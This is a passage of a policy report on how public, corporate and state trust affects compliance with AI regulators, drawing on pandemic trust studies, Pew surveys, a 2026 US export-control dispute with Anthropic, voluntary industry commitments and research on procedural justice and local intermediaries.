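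Governments can become less careful too. According to research by Toshkov and colleagues, cited in the meta-analysis, governments with trusting citizens could be slower to impose strict measures because they relied on recommendations instead, and more people died as a result.

Both problems could arise with AI. Someone who believes a government institute has tested her chatbot may stop checking what it says about her medicines, even though the institute tested only whether it would help build weapons. A government that trusts AI companies may settle for their promises. Nobody has measured either effect for AI oversight, but both are reasons not to aim for the highest possible trust.

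Writing about institutions in general, Kołczyńska and Bürkner (2026) argue in *Does political trust strengthen democracy?* that checks and balances and watchdogs exist because people were wary of power, and that trust does good when the institution deserves it. An AI oversight body is a watchdog, and a public that trusted AI companies completely would see no need for one.

### Who has to obey an AI oversight body

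The pandemic rules applied to everyone, but whether "people" will comply with an AI regulator is three questions, about companies, states and the public, and each needs different evidence.

Companies comply by, for example, testing a model before release, handing over documents or withdrawing the model when told to. States comply by putting international rules into their own law and applying them to their own companies and armed forces. Their compliance depends largely on relations between governments. Members of the public comply through how they use AI, such as by labelling a generated video or not using an app to undress a classmate in a photograph.

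Neither meta-analysis offers much evidence about companies. About 96% of the estimates in the broader one describe individuals, and the rest compare countries. A company's lawyers will advise it to obey a binding order whether or not its chief executive trusts the official who signed it.

### An order that a company obeyed but disputed

A recent American case shows that compliance can have little to do with trust. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

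The export control order arrived at 5:21 pm. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the models were offline by 10:29 pm. The Associated Press story called the export controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. The president had signed an order for a voluntary testing framework ten days earlier.

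Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed both the reasons and the procedure. It said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which Anthropic understood to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a bypass. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, but said this order did not meet that standard.

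Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior administration official blamed the controls on Anthropic's response to concerns about the model, which had damaged the government's trust in the company. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of the security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

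Neither side trusted the other much, yet the company complied within hours. Public support also seems to have had little to do with the company's compliance, since most Americans Verasight polled during the dispute had no opinion on it.

This case involves only one company obeying its home government, under a law that makes deliberate violation a crime. Anthropic also supports some government control over releases, so another developer might have gone to court first. A distrustful company can obey an order and still make the regulator's work harder afterwards, for instance by sharing less information. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations, which together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. The institute can't compel a company to allow this testing, so the testing depends on trust between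 the institute and a few developers rather than on public trust.

### Fines, markets and the regulator's budget

The European Commission can also fine companies that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

If such a company cared only about money, it would compare the cost of obeying a rule with the fine it could expect for breaking it. Public opinion can affect that comparison through the regulator's budget, as in this invented example.

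| Invented figures | Well-funded regulator | After budget cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of obeying the rule | €50 million | €50 million |
| Fine if caught | €600 million | €600 million |
| Chance of being caught and fined | 12% | 6% |
| Expected fine | €72 million | €36 million |
| Cheaper choice | Obey | Break the rule |

The company trusts the regulator equally in both columns. It breaks the rule in the second because legislators have cut the number of inspectors, perhaps after voters lost interest or confidence in the regulator. The company complies until the chance of being caught and fined falls below about 8%, and then it breaks the rule. Gradual loss of public support could therefore have no visible effect on companies for years.

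Losing access to the European market could cost a company far more than a fine. If the company in the example would lose €4 billion in sales that way, even a 6% chance of exclusion would mean an expected loss of €240 million, and obeying the rules would again be cheaper than breaking them. Strong penalties can make up for weak enforcement, provided that companies believe the regulator would really use them. Public support may matter most in sustaining that belief, since users will complain if a commissioner bans a popular chatbot.

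Unlike large developers, smaller firms are too numerous for a regulator to watch closely. Kołczyńska and Bürkner point out that widespread voluntary cooperation lowers the cost of enforcing the law. A small travel agency's owner who must decide whether to tell customers that they are talking to a machine is in much the same position as the plumber with his cash jobs. The research on individuals is therefore a better guide to her behaviour than to that of a large developer.

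### Promises without penalties

The White House Accord tests what companies do when no law or penalty compels them. At the signing, President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text adds that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time, so one practical reason for companies to keep them is to show that a law is unnecessary.

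Stan notes that the six signatories have promised that by 31 December they will hire an external auditor and announce a plan and timetable for their technical safety controls.

As of early December, the deadline has not arrived, so we don't yet know whether the companies will meet it. It will be easy to see whether each company has hired an auditor, but much harder to tell whether the auditor has examined anything important.

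An earlier set of promises to the White House suggests that companies will keep some of these and neglect others. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well 16 companies had kept eight commitments that they began signing in 2023. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 specific actions, such as having outsiders test a model or offering rewards for finding security flaws. They searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had taken each action.

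On average, the companies scored 53%, or about 16 of the 30 actions. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Their average score there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and most of the commitments didn't require publication, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. A company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights, and the commitment on weights was a poor fit for some companies because they hardly develop models. A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything, because a company might have done the same without them.

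The researchers mainly criticized the lack of any way to monitor the promises. The accord improves on the earlier commitments by adding auditors and dates, at least if the companies let outsiders see what the auditors find. Five of its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) also signed the earlier commitments, and Meta and Nvidia were among the 11 that scored zero for protecting model weights.

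Public opinion could have more influence on whether companies keep voluntary commitments than on whether they obey orders. A company that breaks a commitment risks losing customers and staff and provoking legislation, but only if people find out and care. If the public came to expect companies to break their commitments, doing so would cause less scandal, and companies would have less reason to keep them.

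### Where the public's cooperation matters

Public trust probably affects AI oversight most through politics, because voters choose the legislators who give regulators their powers and money. Distrustful people are slightly less likely to vote (the correlation between trust and turnout is 0.06), and those who do vote are slightly more likely to choose parties that reject the political mainstream. Whether that helps or hurts a regulator depends on what those parties think of AI. The effects on whole countries also seem modest. In data from 62 countries over 30 years, Kołczyńska and Bürkner found little evidence that higher trust generally led to better democracy, but stronger evidence that it did in countries that were already highly democratic.

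Regulators also need people to report harm. An inspector testing a chatbot may never see the conversation that persuades a teenager to stop eating, but the teenager's mother might. She will contact the regulator only if she knows it exists and expects it to act. An engineer who finds that his employer has hidden a failed safety test must trust the regulator much more, because he could lose his job if it reveals his name. The meta-analyses didn't examine such reporting. A small loss of trust could matter more here than the average correlations suggest, because a single report may be enough to uncover a serious fault.

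In the pandemic studies, trust correlated most strongly with belief in conspiracy theories (−0.23), about twice as strongly as with vaccination or compliance. Some of this link is almost a matter of definition, since people who believe that the government invented a disease are unlikely to trust the government. But distrust could also make an agency's warnings less effective. If an agency warned that criminals were using a voice-cloning app to imitate people's relatives, the people most suspicious of the agency might be the last to take precautions.

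Test results are harder to believe when the testing procedure is secret. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August the White House went through its unpublished testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. People who haven't seen the framework can't follow the procedure and have to take the results on faith.

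Limits on personal use of AI are the closest parallel to the pandemic rules. If a law required ten million people to label the AI-generated videos they post and compliance fell by 1.3 percentage points, 130,000 more people would be breaking it, far too many to prosecute. A regulator can avoid much of this problem by requiring the companies that run video generators to add the label automatically. That doesn't work when people download a model and run it at home, because they can remove the label and no company can close their account.

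## Evidence on trust in foreign and international regulators

Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. People trusted the European Union about as much as their own country, and the United States and China much less. If people were withdrawing their trust into local circles, they would trust all three foreign regulators much less than their own, so distance can't explain the pattern. People's general opinion of each power explains a good deal of it.

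### Trust in Brussels, Washington and Beijing

Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and surveyed another 3,605 in the United States in March. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how many had "a lot" of or "some" trust in each power to regulate the use of AI effectively. The median is the middle figure when the countries are ranked.

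| Trust to regulate AI effectively | Own country | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Median of the 25 countries** | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| Canada | 64% | 57% | 33% | 17% |
| Poland | 53% | 44% | 37% | 13% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | – | 13% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |

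In seven of the nine EU member states surveyed, people trusted the EU at least as much as their own country. The exceptions were Poland and, by one point, Sweden. People in member states have some say in what the EU does, so they may not think of it as foreign. Americans have no say in it, yet they trusted the EU about as much as they trusted the United States, and slightly fewer distrusted the EU (40%) than the United States (47%).

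Canadians trusted the neighboring United States much less than the EU. Greeks and Nigerians trusted all three foreign powers more than their own country. India fits the idea of narrow trust better, but almost two-thirds of Indians still trusted the United States.

A Nigerian who says she trusts the EU to regulate AI effectively may mean only that Europeans can manage their own affairs, and she might still object to European officials inspecting a company in Lagos. Pew also ran the survey more than a year before the European Commission could enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, so respondents were judging a regulator with almost no record.

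The national figures are uncertain. In the Ipsos survey that Stanford HAI reports, from the same spring as Pew's, 49% of Germans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 70% in Pew's survey. In Argentina, the Ipsos figure was higher, at 61% compared with Pew's 33%. Pew asked about the country and Ipsos about the government, but that can hardly explain large gaps in opposite directions. Comparing Pew's four columns with each other is safer, since the same people answered all four questions.

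### Opinion of the power behind the regulator

Few people know much about how the EU regulates AI, so they probably judge it by their general opinion of the EU. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* shows that people who view the EU or the United States favourably are much more likely to trust it to regulate AI. Among Poles, 61% of those with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. Among Turks, the figures for the United States were 57% and 12%.

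Given the Polish figures, overall trust of 44% implies that about 61% of Poles viewed the EU favourably. If that share fell by ten points, for example because of a dispute over farming, trust in the EU on AI would fall by roughly four points, even if its AI Office had changed nothing. This assumes that people who turn against the EU would then trust it on AI at the same rate as its existing critics.

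Politics has a similar effect. Pew found that 43% of Germans with a favourable view of Alternative for Germany (AfD) trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of other Germans. Eight other right-wing populist parties in Europe showed the same pattern, with gaps of between 12 points (the Party for Freedom in the Netherlands) and 21 points (the Sweden Democrats).

Supporters of eight of the nine parties, including the AfD, were more likely than their compatriots to trust the United States to regulate AI, so these gaps don't show that people with narrow trust reject distant regulators. Germans who distrust the EU but trust the United States prefer one distant power to another, probably because they like its politics better. Donald Trump had just returned to the presidency when Pew ran the survey. There was a similar political divide in Australia, where 53% of people on the right trusted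 the United States on AI, compared with 15% of those on the left.

Populist beliefs don't reliably predict distrust of international bodies either. In *Representation matters*, van der Veer and Onderco (2025) surveyed people in five European countries about four international organisations. They measured populist attitudes, such as the belief that a corrupt elite works against ordinary people, and technocratic ones, such as the belief that experts should govern. Whether either set of attitudes was related to trust depended on the organisation, the person's ideology and the country's experience of populists in power.

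People who were mainly excited about AI generally had more trust in their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece, for example, 62% of those who were mainly excited trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned.

### Congruence and compensation

Political scientists have two rival accounts of how trust in domestic institutions affects trust in international ones. According to the congruence account, people extend their distrust of domestic institutions to international ones. Someone who thinks national politicians are dishonest, for example, assumes that members of the European Parliament are too. According to the compensation account, distrust of domestic institutions makes international ones more attractive, because people hope that a body such as the EU will monitor their national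 parliament.

If the congruence account is right, a national scandal will also reduce public support for international AI bodies, but it will increase that support if the compensation account is right.

*Institutional trust and multilevel government in the European Union* (Muñoz, Torcal and Bonet, 2011) tested both accounts with data from the European Social Survey, using a statistical model that separates differences between people in the same country from differences between countries. Both accounts were partly right. Within a country, people who trusted national institutions more also trusted the European Parliament more. But living in a country with well-trusted, well-run institutions made people trust the European Parliament less, other things being equal.

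Jordi Muñoz explains these results in *La confiança en les institucions estatals i europees, a prova* (UABDivulga, 2012), a Catalan summary of the research, which covered 22 member states. Some people are more inclined than others to trust institutions of any kind, and many know so little about the EU that they judge it by what they know of their own state. Both tendencies produce congruence between trust in national and European institutions. But where corruption is common, people compare the two levels of government, and the European one looks better.

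A simple equation shows how both can hold at once. Trust runs from 0 to 10, and the numbers are invented:

Trust in the European Parliament = 3 + 0.6 × (the person's trust in national institutions) − 0.4 × (the country's average trust in them)

Compensation means that, of two people who trust their national institutions equally, the one in the country with lower average trust will trust the European Parliament more. Suppose both rate their trust in national institutions at 4. The one in a country where the average is 6 rates the European Parliament at 3.0, while the one in a country where the average is 3 rates it at 4.2. The European Parliament's average rating is still higher in the first country (4.2) than in the second (3.6). This is because more people in the first country trust their national institutions, and congruence, the tendency of such people to trust the European Parliament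 too, is stronger than compensation.

In this example, if one person's trust in national institutions falls by a point while everyone else's stays the same, that person's trust in the European Parliament falls by 0.6 points. If everyone in the country loses a point, trust in the European Parliament falls by only 0.2 points on average. A general decline in domestic trust would then reduce trust in international bodies less than a comparison of individuals suggests.

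Pew's figures on AI are consistent with this. Across the nine EU members, the share of people who trust their own country on AI correlates at about 0.9 with the share who trust the EU. When the first share is ten points lower, the second tends to be about seven points lower. Greeks trust the EU on AI much less than Germans do, as congruence predicts, but they trust it more than they trust Greece. Nine countries are too few to support a firm conclusion. The correlation is only about 0.4 in the other 16 countries, where people have less reason to think of the EU as another layer of their own government.

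Christine Arnold and her co-authors found that a country's level of corruption drives the relationship between domestic and European trust, although most of the variation in trust in EU institutions comes from differences between individuals. This supports Muñoz's explanation and suggests that an international AI body would gain most from compensation where national regulators are known to take bribes.

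*Congruence, national context and trust in European institutions* (2019) followed the same people in Spain over time and found that growing distrust at home carried over to the EU. In the recent Greek surveys, trust in the national parliament and in the EU rose together. Congruence therefore seems to be the stronger force over time, at least in two countries hit hard by the same financial crisis.

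### A common cause of both kinds of trust

The EU is unusual among international bodies because it makes binding law and its citizens elect a parliament. A global AI body would probably look more like a UN agency. In *The social legitimacy of international organisations*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2014) compared three explanations for people's confidence in the UN, using World Values Survey and European Values Study data from 26 countries. People might have confidence in the UN because it represents them, because it performs well, or because they extend their confidence in domestic institutions to it.

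The data gave little support to representation as an explanation for confidence in the UN, but performance and confidence in domestic institutions both mattered. Each one-unit rise in an index of confidence in domestic institutions was associated with 71% higher odds of greater confidence in the UN. If someone had a 50% chance of exceeding a given level of confidence in the UN, a one-unit rise in the index would correspond to a 63% chance.

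Dellmuth and Tallberg later surveyed 1,938 people in Germany, the UK and the United States about their confidence in their government and in the UN, the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund. Germans and Britons also rated the EU. Confidence in national and international institutions had a correlation of 0.51, but the link was no stronger among people who rarely followed the news or discussed politics. Dellmuth and Tallberg were testing the usual explanation for the link, which is that people use another shortcut and judge the UN, which they know little about, by the government they know better. If that were right, the link should have been strongest among people who paid least attention to politics.

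They proposed instead that generalized trust influences confidence in both national governments and international bodies, because people who expect strangers to cheat expect the same in any joint enterprise, whether its members are taxpayers or states. In the three countries combined, people who trusted others more had more confidence in both their government and the international bodies, by about the same amount. About 30% of the association between generalized trust and confidence in international bodies was indirect, through confidence in the government.

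This gives some support to the third claim, that people with narrow trust are less supportive of distant regulators. But people who distrusted strangers also had less confidence in their own government, so distance doesn't seem to be the reason. The survey also used the question about "most people", which is a poor measure of trust radius.

The results also differed between countries. In the UK, generalized trust was unrelated to confidence in the government, and confidence in the government accounted for only 6% of the association between generalized trust and international confidence. In the United States, the share was 70%, and generalized trust had no clear direct link to international confidence. More recently, Pew Research Center's *People who trust others tend to support international cooperation* reports that in many countries outside the United States, people who trust others more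 view several international organisations more positively.

A thesis by Zeegers (2025) offers some evidence for another version of the shortcut idea. In OECD survey data, trust in the national government strongly predicted trust in international organisations among people who felt unable to take part in politics, and less strongly among those who felt able. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because feeling able to take part in politics is different from being well informed. The finding still needs to be confirmed by more studies.

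### Whether international bodies are losing trust faster

In Vision of Humanity's *Is public trust in the UN falling?*, Albert Trithart and Felix Romier of the International Peace Institute compare surveys and find that trust in governments and parliaments fell significantly between 1999 and 2022, while trust in the UN fell more gradually. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people were retreating from distant institutions. People still trust the UN more than they trust national governments.

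Public opinion of the UN has worsened recently. In Edelman's surveys, trust in the UN fell in 23 of 27 countries between autumn 2021 and autumn 2024. In Pew's surveys, the average share of people with a favourable view of it fell from 65.2% to 59.7% between 2021 and 2024. But Edelman's measure had risen for several years before that, so the fall only returned it to about its 2018 level.

Many people also hold the opinions behind these figures only weakly. In one global survey in 2020, more than half of respondents said they knew little about the UN and saw it as remote from their lives. A remote body can keep people's goodwill partly because it demands nothing of them. An AI inspectorate might soon lose that goodwill if it made a popular chatbot worse.

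Averages can also hide a growing group of opponents. Suppose everyone gives an institution 5 out of 10, and later half give it 2 and half give it 8. The average hasn't moved, but millions of people might now vote for a party that promises to leave the institution. Bauer and Morisi (2023) found in *Has Trust in the European Parliament Polarized?* that trust in the Parliament declined and became more polarized between 2002 and 2020. In the United States, 71% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans had a favourable view of the UN in 2024, and Trithart and Romier consider this widening divide a bigger change than the fall in the average.

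### Foreign inspectors in a national company

Some proposals for global AI oversight take the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. An AI equivalent might send inspectors to data centres to check what companies are training. The public in each country would have to trust foreign inspectors, and governments would have to accept findings about their own companies.

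Nobody seems to have polled people on such an inspection, but Pew's results suggest that the inspectors' nationality would matter. Only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese trust China to regulate AI effectively. Americans would probably be more suspicious of a report on an American company if Chinese officials had helped write it. Pew did not survey China, so its figures can't show how Chinese people would react to American inspectors. Lundgren and Tallberg found a preference for international AI rules in most countries, but not in China or the United States, the two countries whose cooperation an inspectorate would need most.

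People are likely to disagree about whether a single country should be able to block an international body's decisions. According to SciPod's *How citizens' identities shape their support for international organizations*, people with a more cosmopolitan outlook preferred majority voting, while less cosmopolitan people strongly preferred to give each country a veto. In an AI inspectorate, a veto would reassure the second group, but it would also let a government suppress a damaging report on its own leading developer.

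When a government disputes an international regulator's finding, the public may well side with the government. *Legitimacy Politics* (2023) describes an experiment in Germany, the UK and the United States in which statements by member governments and non-governmental organisations changed people's views of international bodies more than statements by the bodies themselves. If international inspectors reported that a company had hidden a dangerous fault, and the company's government called the report biased, the government would probably influence the public more than the inspectors would. Support for the inspectors from a respected domestic campaign group could offset this.

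It is less clear how much politicians can damage an international body's reputation in general. Xu, Küssau and colleagues (2025), in *Political Elites and Attitudes Toward International Organizations in the Trump Era*, report a significant "Trump effect" in 2020 American survey data on the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN and NATO. But people who already disliked these bodies may have been drawn to Trump. Trithart and Romier cite two surveys, one in three countries and one in ten, which found that governments' criticism of the UN had little effect on public opinion of it.

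### Why governments comply

A government can ignore an international body that its voters support. Trump withdrew the United States from the WHO, although 59% of Americans said in 2024 that their country benefited from membership and 39% disagreed. He has also proposed ending American funding for UN peacekeeping, although 60% of Americans want the country to pay its share on time and in full. Few people choose a president based on such questions, so a leader can usually defy the majority at little electoral risk.

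Van der Veer and Onderco cite research finding that national leaders defend or attack international organisations mainly for practical and strategic reasons, and less because of populist or technocratic beliefs. A state whose companies lead in AI has more to lose from strict inspections than one that imports all its AI models. The importing state may welcome inspections as a way to learn what it is buying.

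Even a government that wants every state to follow the rules may break them if it can do so secretly. Suppose that training a forbidden model would be worth €4 billion to a state if nobody found out. If others did find out, it would lose €6 billion, because its partners would restrict trade and its rivals would stop holding back. If *p* is the chance of discovery, the expected gain from cheating, in billions of euros, is

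4 × (1 − *p*) − 6 × *p* = 4 − 10*p*

A government gains on average from cheating when the chance of discovery is below 40%. Public opinion can move this threshold by changing the cost of being caught. If voters would punish the government for breaking its word, and the government valued that loss at a further €2 billion, the threshold would fall to about 33%. If voters would instead approve of it for standing up to foreigners, reducing the cost to €4 billion, the threshold would rise to 50%.

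With these invented numbers, a state will cheat if its chance of being caught is 10% and comply if it is 60%, whatever its voters think. Public opinion can change the decision only when the chance is between those two values. When detection is poor, better verification, such as inspectors with access to data centres or records of where advanced chips go, can therefore do more than public support to secure compliance.

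Verification also affects states that would prefer to comply. A government that can't tell whether its rival is secretly training a forbidden model may train one itself as a precaution, even if both governments would prefer that neither did. Voters can punish a violation only if somebody discovers it, so even a public that strongly supports the agreement depends on inspectors to find out whether its own government is complying.

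## Studies of what earns support for a regulator when trust is low

Even an oversight body with good inspectors needs legislators to fund it and voters to tolerate its decisions, and trust in government may not recover in time to help. An AI regulator could try to earn support by treating people fairly, giving them a say, keeping its distance from politicians and companies, or working through local people whom the public already trusts. Researchers have studied all of these approaches, but mostly in policing, health and government in general, so what follows about AI regulators is largely inference.

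### Fair procedure

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler argued that people judge an authority more by whether it treats them fairly than by whether it decides in their favour. He drew on interviews with people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts. For example, a driver may accept a speeding fine if the officer listens to her explanation and fines everyone else who drives that fast.

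Researchers call this kind of fairness procedural justice. *Procedural justice and police legitimacy*, a review of policing programmes, lists its elements as encouraging people to take part, staying neutral, showing trustworthy motives, and treating people with dignity and respect. According to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice*, researchers have since applied the idea to families, schools and, perhaps most of all, the police.

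Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, combined 196 estimates from 64 studies. People who thought the authorities were fair were more likely to see them as legitimate, and people who saw them as legitimate were more likely to obey the law. Both links also appeared in studies that followed people over time. The direct link between fairness and compliance was weak, and it was not statistically significant in those studies. Fairness therefore seems to increase compliance mainly by leading people to believe that the authority has the right to decide.

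Programmes that changed how the police behaved give this account weaker support. The policing review found that on average they improved compliance, cooperation and satisfaction with the police, but their effect on legitimacy could have been due to chance. This is a problem for the account because legitimacy is supposed to produce the other improvements. Perhaps too few programmes measured legitimacy well. It's also possible that people who like the police call them both fair and legitimate, in which case some of the link between fairness and legitimacy in surveys reflects a general liking for the police.

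Randomised trials have given mixed results too. In Queensland, police followed a script based on Tyler's ideas at half of 60 roadside breath-testing operations. Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues (2013) found that drivers who heard the script thought the officers were fairer and, as a result, thought somewhat better of the police in general. But most drivers did not return the questionnaire. In a similar trial in Scotland, MacQueen and Bradford (2015) found that drivers who heard the police's new approach were less satisfied than those who got an ordinary stop. Some officers seem to have resented being told how to talk to people, and drivers may well have noticed.

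Few members of the public will ever meet an AI inspector, so fair treatment matters most directly to companies. Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 export control order while objecting to the procedure behind it. A fairer procedure seems likely to have made the company more cooperative afterwards, but we can't establish that from research on drivers.

Most people will know the regulator only through the decisions and reasons it publishes. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2021), in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies*, tested whether publishing these increases trust. They told some of their 1,546 Dutch participants how a regulator had chosen between punishing an organisation and showing leniency. This increased trust in two of the three regulators studied, so openness helps in some fields, but a regulator can't rely on it.

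### A say in decisions

The OECD's 2025 trust survey found a very large difference in trust between people who feel they have a say in government and people who don't. The table uses figures from the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026).

| Statement | Trust in national government, if true | If not true | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People like me have a say in what the government does | 69% | 22% | 47 |
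| I am confident I can take part in politics | 55% | 28% | 27 |
| I voted, or would have voted, for a party now in government | 54% | 28% | 26 |

The gap averages 47 points, ranging from 36 in Chile to 60 in Australia. When it announced the results, the OECD called having a say in political decisions an important driver of trust.

In the OECD's statistical analysis, a rise of one standard deviation in people's sense of having a say is associated with an increase of just over three percentage points in the chance that they trust the national government.

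The two estimates differ partly because they use different units. The 47-point gap is between everyone who feels they have a say (31%) and everyone who feels they don't (52%). If the answers follow a bell curve, the averages of those two groups are about 1.9 standard deviations apart. Multiplying the smaller estimate by 1.9 gives about six points, which is a fairer comparison with the 47.

The rest comes from what the analysis holds constant. The OECD's *Technical details about the data collection and regression analysis* explains that the model includes 27 perceptions of government, along with education, money worries, trust in other people and support for the governing party. It therefore estimates how much more a person who feels heard trusts the government than someone who doesn't feel heard but agrees with her about everything else, such as whether officials use evidence and treat applicants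 fairly. Few such pairs exist, because people who feel heard usually think well of the government in other ways too.

Party loyalty accounts for little of the 47-point gap in trust. Among supporters of governing parties, 38% feel they have a say, compared with 25% of other people. A rough calculation suggests that supporters make up about 56% of those who feel they have a say and 41% of everyone else. Since supporters are 26 points more likely to trust the government, this difference would produce only about four points of the gap. Most of the gap must come from the other perceptions.

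The true effect of giving people a say could lie anywhere between six and 47 points, or even below six. If people who like the government answer every question about it favourably, 47 points is far too high. But if being heard also convinces people that officials weigh the evidence properly, six points is too low, because the model attributes the resulting trust to their view of the evidence. The OECD warns that the links may not be causal, and that trust and perceptions of government probably influence each other.

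People seem to care more about whether officials take an interest in them than about how many chances they get to speak. In the OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026), people who said elected officials don't care what people like them want were 16 points less likely to trust the government. The gap was three points for those who said they had too few opportunities to talk to officials. 32% thought a government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation, and 8% had taken part in one in the past year. The OECD cautions that token consultations can damage trust.

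*Lost in Translation* (2025) compares government consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia and argues that policymakers were not really listening. Fewer than 1% of the population took part in each country, and officials did little to show what they had done with the comments. People evidently don't expect an AI regulator to answer the main objections in public, including those it rejects.

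A reputation for using evidence might help a technical agency more than consultation would. The OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026) reports that, in the same statistical model, trust in the national government was most strongly associated with the belief that government bases its decisions on the best available evidence. The association was six points for each standard deviation, nearly twice the figure for having a say, but it has the same weaknesses as that figure does as evidence of causation.

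### Independence from government and industry

Britons and Americans tell pollsters they like the idea of independent regulators and experts. Specialists in regulation tend to agree. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues write in *Independent agencies, credible policies* that their field has a foundational assumption that more independent agencies will have more credible policies.

Experiments give less support than one might expect to the assumption that independence increases trust in a regulator. Feinstein (2024) had Americans read short accounts of decisions by government agencies, some describing the agency as controlled by the president and others as independent. Neither arrangement made people see the agency as more accountable. An agency can be credible without being accountable, so this doesn't settle whether independence increases trust, but it suggests that a statutory guarantee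 of an AI regulator's independence would not impress the public much by itself.

Performance may matter more than formal design. *What drives trust in regulatory agencies* reports an experiment with 752 decision-makers in six countries, including politicians, officials, interest groups and people from regulated organisations. Their trust in an agency depended on how well it performed, and whether it was national or European made no difference in itself. This is further evidence against the idea that distance causes distrust. However, the participants follow regulators for a living, and voters may not know how an agency has performed.

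Formal neutrality only partly protects an institution from party politics. According to the OECD, the gap in trust between government supporters and other people is 26 percentage points for national governments, 15 for the civil service and 12 for the police. In 17 countries with comparable data, the civil service gap grew from 10 points in 2021 to 15 in 2025. Trust hardly changed among government supporters but fell from 47% to 42% among other people. An AI agency staffed by neutral officials could therefore still lose the confidence of voters who dislike the government.

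Many people doubt that their government is independent of industry. In the OECD survey, 32% thought their government would be likely to refuse a corporation's demand for a policy that could harm society, and 41% thought a refusal unlikely. People's desire to keep companies out of AI rule-making seems to depend on what the AI is used for. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people preferred government to technology firms as the source of rules for AI in policing, but had no clear preference between the two for AI in the workplace. Theirs is one of the few results on this subject that concern AI regulation itself.

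A drawback of independence is that voters can't remove the people who run an agency they think is too strict or too lenient. No agency can be completely independent in any case, because somebody has to appoint its head and pay its staff. The UK's AI Security Institute depends on ministers for its budget and on AI companies for access to their models, so it would struggle to convince a suspicious public that it was independent of either.

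### Working through people who are trusted locally

If people trust only those close to them, a distant regulator could ask those they trust for help reaching the public. Local government is an obvious partner. In the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), 46% of people trusted their local government and 40% trusted their national one. Local government led by 30 points in France, but people in Iceland, Mexico, Norway and South Korea trusted the national government more. The best predictor of trust in local government was the belief that one could voice an opinion on decisions affecting one's community. A one-standard-deviation increase in that belief was associated with about six points more trust.

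Trials in American barbershops come closer to testing whether a trusted local person can change behaviour. Many Black men in the United States have untreated high blood pressure, partly because they distrust doctors. In *Effectiveness of a Barber-Based Intervention for Improving Hypertension Control in Black Men*, Victor, Ravenell and colleagues (2011) studied 17 barbershops in the Dallas area. Barbers in some shops measured customers' blood pressure and encouraged those with high readings to see a doctor, while customers in the other shops got pamphlets. The share of men with controlled blood pressure rose about nine percentage points more in the shops where barbers took readings, with a plausible range of one to 17 points.

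A later trial, *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Blood-Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops* (Victor, Lynch and colleagues, 2018), had a much larger effect. It enrolled 319 men at 52 shops in Los Angeles. Barbers in both groups encouraged the men to look after their blood pressure, but in one group a pharmacist also came to the shop and prescribed medicine. After six months, 64% of the men in that group had reached a healthy blood pressure, compared with 12% in the other group.

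In the second trial, both groups had the barber's encouragement, so the difference between them came from the pharmacist. The barber may have made customers more willing to accept treatment from a stranger, but the trial can't separate that effect from the convenience of being treated during a haircut. The Dallas trial is a better guide to the barber's own influence, which was useful but modest.

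No comparable trial seems to exist for AI oversight. If the barbershop results carry over, a regulator would gain more by offering a service through local people than by asking them to repeat its messages. For example, it could train librarians to help people report chatbots that give dangerous advice, and make sure someone replies. This might produce more reports of harm, but it would do little to make AI developers comply.

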